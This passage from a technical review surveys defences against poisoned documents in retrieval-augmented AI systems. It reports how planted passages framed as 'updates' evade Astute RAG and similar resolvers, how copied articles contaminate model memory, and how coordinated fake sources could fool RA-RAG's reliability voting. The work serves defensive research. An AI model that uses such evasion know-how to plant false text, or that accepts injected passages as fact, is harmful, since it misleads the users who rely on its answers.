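Zhu and colleagues measured a method's accuracy separately for cases where only the document's answer was correct and cases where only the model's answer from memory was. Low accuracy in the first group means many false alarms. The table compares SABER, without the option to decline, with a simpler method in which Llama-3.1-8B judges its own answer from memory in words.

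| Benchmark | Self-judgement: only document right | Self-judgement: only memory right | SABER: only document right | SABER: only memory right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 55% | 63% | 93% | 72% |
| ConflictQA | 38% | 72% | 97% | 85% |
| ConflictBank | 78% | 38% | 97% | 88% |
| TriviaQA | 50% | 86% | 67% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 67% | 59% | 73% | 65% |

SABER does better in every column, and on the first three benchmarks it seldom rejects a true document. On TriviaQA it still rejects the true document in a third of the relevant cases, though there are only about 24 of these. The model's memory is usually right on TriviaQA, so the classifiers may have learned to favour it.

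Declining to answer reduces errors but also costs correct answers. Converted to 1,000 questions, the results for Llama-3.1-8B at three thresholds were as follows:

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 612 | 228 | 160 |
| 0.50 | 545 | 106 | 349 |
| 0.95 | 380 | 32 | 588 |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.50 prevents 122 wrong answers and loses 67 right ones, which is worthwhile for most purposes. Raising it further to 0.95 prevents another 74 wrong answers but loses another 165 right ones, which might make sense for questions about drug doses but probably not for an office help desk.

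At the default threshold, the four models left between 35% and 42% of questions unanswered and got between 13% and 17% of the rest wrong. Even a perfect system would have left many questions unanswered, because neither source was right on about 40% of Llama-3.1-8B's questions. With the same model, the best prompting-only alternative left 40% of questions unanswered and got 29% of the rest wrong.

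A company would have more trouble using SABER on its own files. The classifiers need access to the model's internals and thousands of questions with known answers, and they don't always transfer to new material. When Zhu and colleagues left one benchmark out of training and tested on it, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by less than 2 points on TriviaQA but from 80% to 54% on ConflictBank. They tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

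## Missed injections: false text that does not look like a contradiction

A resolver that accepts genuine news more readily will also accept more false news. This is a problem for premise 6, that injected passages contradict the model's own knowledge.

### What a contradiction check can reject

A strict contradiction check rejects a passage only if its claim and the facts the model remembers can't both be true. But those facts stop when training ends, and knowing who ran a company then is compatible with any claim about who took over later. Both true and false claims about recent changes therefore pass the check.

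A cruder check that compares only the two names catches the false update but also rejects the true one. The model's memory doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

Asking the model directly whether a claim is true doesn't solve this. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers taught models an invented fact and then replaced the answer throughout the training data. The models gave the new answer when asked to produce one, but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked to verify a claim.

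Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied models that forecast events from news archives. None of the models knew about any of 20 dated events from 2026. When asked whether an article was fabricated, the models flagged the fabricated ones, but also nearly half of the genuine ones. When the models were forecasting, a single fabricated article reversed between 74% and 82% of the forecasts that had favored the opposite outcome.

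### Direct contradictions and claims of change

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, tested whether resolvers miss this kind of claim. They took 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, planted one passage per question, and retrieved five passages for each. Some of the planted passages came from PoisonedRAG and directly contradicted the right answer. Others presented the false answer as an update. Five models answered the questions with plain RAG and with each of three resolvers.

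A language model judged the answers. If an answer treated both the true and the false claim as plausible, the model counted it towards both accuracy and ASR, so the two can add up to more than 100%. The table shows averages over the 15 combinations of model and question set.

| System | Accuracy, nothing planted | ASR, direct contradiction | ASR, claimed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 77% | 50% | 76% |
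| Astute RAG | 89% | 9% | 38% |
| FaithfulRAG | 74% | 49% | 79% |
| MADAM-RAG | 59% | 17% | 33% |

Astute RAG stopped about four-fifths of the direct contradictions that would otherwise have succeeded, but only half of the claimed updates. FaithfulRAG gave essentially no protection against either. This fits the earlier suspicion about a system that does well on benchmarks that treat the document's answer as correct. MADAM-RAG had the lowest attack success rate for claimed updates, but it answered far fewer questions correctly, even when the documents contained no planted text.

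On Natural Questions, the retriever returned 83% of the updates and 99% of the direct contradictions, so easier retrieval doesn't explain why the updates succeeded. When the retriever did return the planted passage, Astute RAG's average ASR was 45% for updates and 7% for contradictions. The two sets of passages also differed in other ways, so the framing may not explain the whole gap.

The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the results for Astute RAG on Natural Questions:

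| Model | Accuracy, nothing planted | Contradiction: accuracy | Contradiction: ASR | Update: accuracy | Update: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 89% | 9% | 84% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 89% | 93% | 3% | 81% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 91% | 5% | 68% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 83% | 11% | 40% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 88% | 8% | 27% | 71% |

Tests using only clean documents and direct contradictions would have made these models look about equally safe. It isn't clear why they differ so much on updates. GPT-5.2 might have a stronger memory of the relevant facts, require better evidence before accepting a change, or be better at the comparison Astute RAG requires. Wang, Zhu and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other. Strong memory alone can't be enough, because GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer 69% of the time with plain RAG. DeepSeek-V3.2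 may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers also used it to generate the planted updates, but Llama did worse on the same passages.

GPT-5.2 with Astute RAG is also vulnerable on HotpotQA, where the attack success rate was 23% for these updates and 49% for CorruptRAG-AK, an older attack that also claims the right answer is out of date.

The researchers also sorted the questions by whether the answer could change. On Natural Questions, averaged over the five models, the updates succeeded against Astute RAG 34% of the time when the answer could change and 40% of the time when it was fixed. On the other two benchmarks, they succeeded somewhat less often when the answer was fixed. The failures on fixed facts look correctable, because a resolver has good reason to reject a claim that such a fact has changed.

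*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) found similar variation when testing five defences on six models against five single-passage attacks. On Natural Questions, Astute RAG kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 9% with GPT-5.2, left it between 29% and 77% with Mistral-7B, and made almost no difference with DeepSeek-V4. RobustRAG, which counts passages and doesn't use the model's memory, kept the ASR between 6% and 21% with every model, as expected when only one passage in five is false. In a test of eight models without defences, direct denials of the right answer succeeded much less often with the four frontier models than with the four cheaper ones (53% compared with 84%), but claimed updates succeeded only a little less often (65% compared with 77%).

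The two studies disagree sharply on one result. For CorruptRAG-AK on HotpotQA, with Astute RAG and GPT-5.2, Zhurekbay and colleagues measured an ASR of 7%, while the other study measured 49%. The two groups chose their questions differently and each used its own set-up, so relying on either figure alone would be unwise.

### When memory and documents share an error

A memory check also misses a false passage if the model learned the same falsehood in training. Models learn from public web text, and RAG systems search much of the same text. One false article can therefore shape the model's memory and later appear among the retrieved documents, where it seems to confirm what the model learned from it.

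Suppose the model's memory and a document are each right 70% of the time, and a wrong source gives one of ten wrong answers at random. If the two are independent and agree, the chance that they are right is 98%. If both come from the same article, the chance is still 70%. A resolver that can't distinguish these cases will be far too confident in some of its answers.

Copying makes it more likely that matching reports share an origin. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many copies were missing from the sample. They also simulated a model that keeps learning from the news, with a second model judging which claims it should learn. Showing the judge only one report from each group of copies cut the share of copied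 lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. This suggests that repetition helps falsehoods get into training data, although a simulation can't show how often this has happened to deployed models.

Asking a second model for its internal answer would help less than it seems, because different developers train on much of the same web text. The missing evidence has to come from a source other than what models learned in training.

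### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where a document came from and who added it. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, the most effective layer of defence excluded every document that wasn't on a list of approved files, without examining its content. The system recognised approved files by a fingerprint computed from each one. The filter kept the planted text out of the retrieved passages. The attacks that still succeeded worked through descriptions in a knowledge graph, which the filter didn't cover.

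Such a list excludes any new document, whether it is poisoned or a genuine amendment, until someone approves it. People who look up regulations often need the newest amendment most.

Approval doesn't make a document true, either. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested a poisoned collection that its publisher had signed and that passed every signature and version check. The model answered all 30 targeted questions correctly from the clean collection and none correctly from the poisoned one, where it gave the false answer to 14 and declined to answer 15. Signatures protect a collection from tampering after the publisher signs it, but not from false text that was already there.

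Most designers would have to build cryptographic provenance for the collection themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer ways to trace an answer to its retrieved sources, but none provides this kind of provenance.

### Publication dates

A reliable date shows whether a claim concerns a period the model's memory covers, but often no such date is available. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tried to recover publication dates for 5,565 pieces of web evidence and found a trusted signal for only 2,232. An archive's timestamp is a poor substitute because it shows only that the page existed by then, not when it was published.

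Models can also use the wrong date. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an old and a new version of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of its last edit and the date it was collected. The collection date does not show when the facts changed, but swapping the two collection dates, which were one day apart, lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 points. Most of the loss remained when the models were told not to choose by collection date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, so the weakness may be temporary.

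*Stale-Document Poisoning* found that large models follow an explicit statement of when a document stopped applying. This only helps if the statement is true, and an attacker can put any date on a page.

### Confirmation from an independent source

A real change of chief executive usually leaves more than one piece of evidence, such as a company filing and a reporter's interview. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a usable test of whether sources are independent. The test traces each source back to its "evidence root", the interview, measurement or dataset that its support ultimately comes from, and requires at least two different roots.

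Models don't reliably apply this test unprompted. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people, which the models' own knowledge could neither confirm nor contradict. phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report and 90% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. It accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Adding a note that all the reports reprinted one story made no significant difference to phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of the false claims to accepting none.

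Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible information could reverse the preference.

Removing copied reports before the model reads them reduces how often it accepts false claims. Metales and colleagues combined a test for shared wording with a test for whether a later report names any new people, places or organisations. On about 15,000 real articles with inserted claims, keeping one report from each group of copies cut phi4's acceptance of copied false claims from around 60% to 9%, and of reworded ones to 14%. The second test was much weaker on ordinary journalism, where it recognised only 17% of the articles that reused another report's material.

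Neither test detects sources that coordinate without copying each other. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) planted three differently worded passages per question, and all three reached the top five in 53% of cases. When at least one passage reached the top five, the attack success rate was 51% with RobustRAG and 58% with no defence. Their filter removes groups of passages that are unusually similar in meaning and close to the question. It cut the attack success rate to 17%, but accuracy on clean documents fell from 33% to 19%, since genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other.

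Requiring two roots has another cost. For the first few hours, a true announcement may have only one.

### Estimated source reliability

A system can also keep track of how often each source is right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that estimates this without human fact-checkers:

1. It answers a set of test questions from each source separately.
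2. It gives all N sources equal weight and picks the answer with the most total weight for each question.
3. It calculates each source's reliability wᵢ, the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Questions the source can't answer don't count.
4. It sets the source's new weight to vᵢ = N·wᵢ − 1 and repeats from step 2 until the weights settle.

To answer a user's question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable, stops once four have provided an answer, and takes a weighted vote:

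ŷ = argmax over y of Σ vᵢ · 1(yᵢ = y)

The last factor is 1 if source i gives answer y and 0 otherwise. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 7.1 and one that is right 10% of the time has a weight of −0.1, so two good sources can outvote seven bad ones.

RA-RAG treats the model's memory as a source of error. If a source has nothing relevant and the model answers from memory, the source gets credit for information it doesn't contain. RA-RAG therefore discards answers that the source's documents don't support.

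Hwang and colleagues tested it with nine simulated sources, some right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, which scored 25% from memory alone.

| Unreliable sources | Plain RAG | RobustRAG | Equal vote | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| 3 of 9 | 50% | 54% | 69% | 72% |
| 5 of 9 | 41% | 37% | 56% | 67% |
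| 7 of 9 | 29% | 20% | 33% | 56% |

With seven unreliable sources, RA-RAG did as well as a version that used the true reliabilities. But the test favored RA-RAG. Each unreliable source chose at random among nine false answers, so the false answers were scattered while the true ones agreed. If one attacker ran all seven sources and had them give the same false answer to each test question, the sources would win the first vote and RA-RAG would probably rate them as the reliable ones.

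The estimates were also fairly accurate for three real sources, which the researchers checked against news search results. For two politicians, RA-RAG estimated reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.54, compared with 0.17 and 0.61 based on fact-checkers' verdicts. For an account on X that posts breaking news, it estimated 0.66, compared with a true value of 0.74. It was least accurate at judging that account's individual claims, because fewer other sources had covered such recent events.

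These estimates could supply the document reliability d, which the weighing rule needs and models judge badly. However, d would then be an average across the source's claims, while an attack targets a single claim. A source that is accurate about everything except the targeted question keeps its high score, and so does a trusted account in the hours after someone hijacks it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hijacking and add that specialised subjects may have too few other sources for cross-checking. A company's internal files often have this problem, since only one document may state a given policy.
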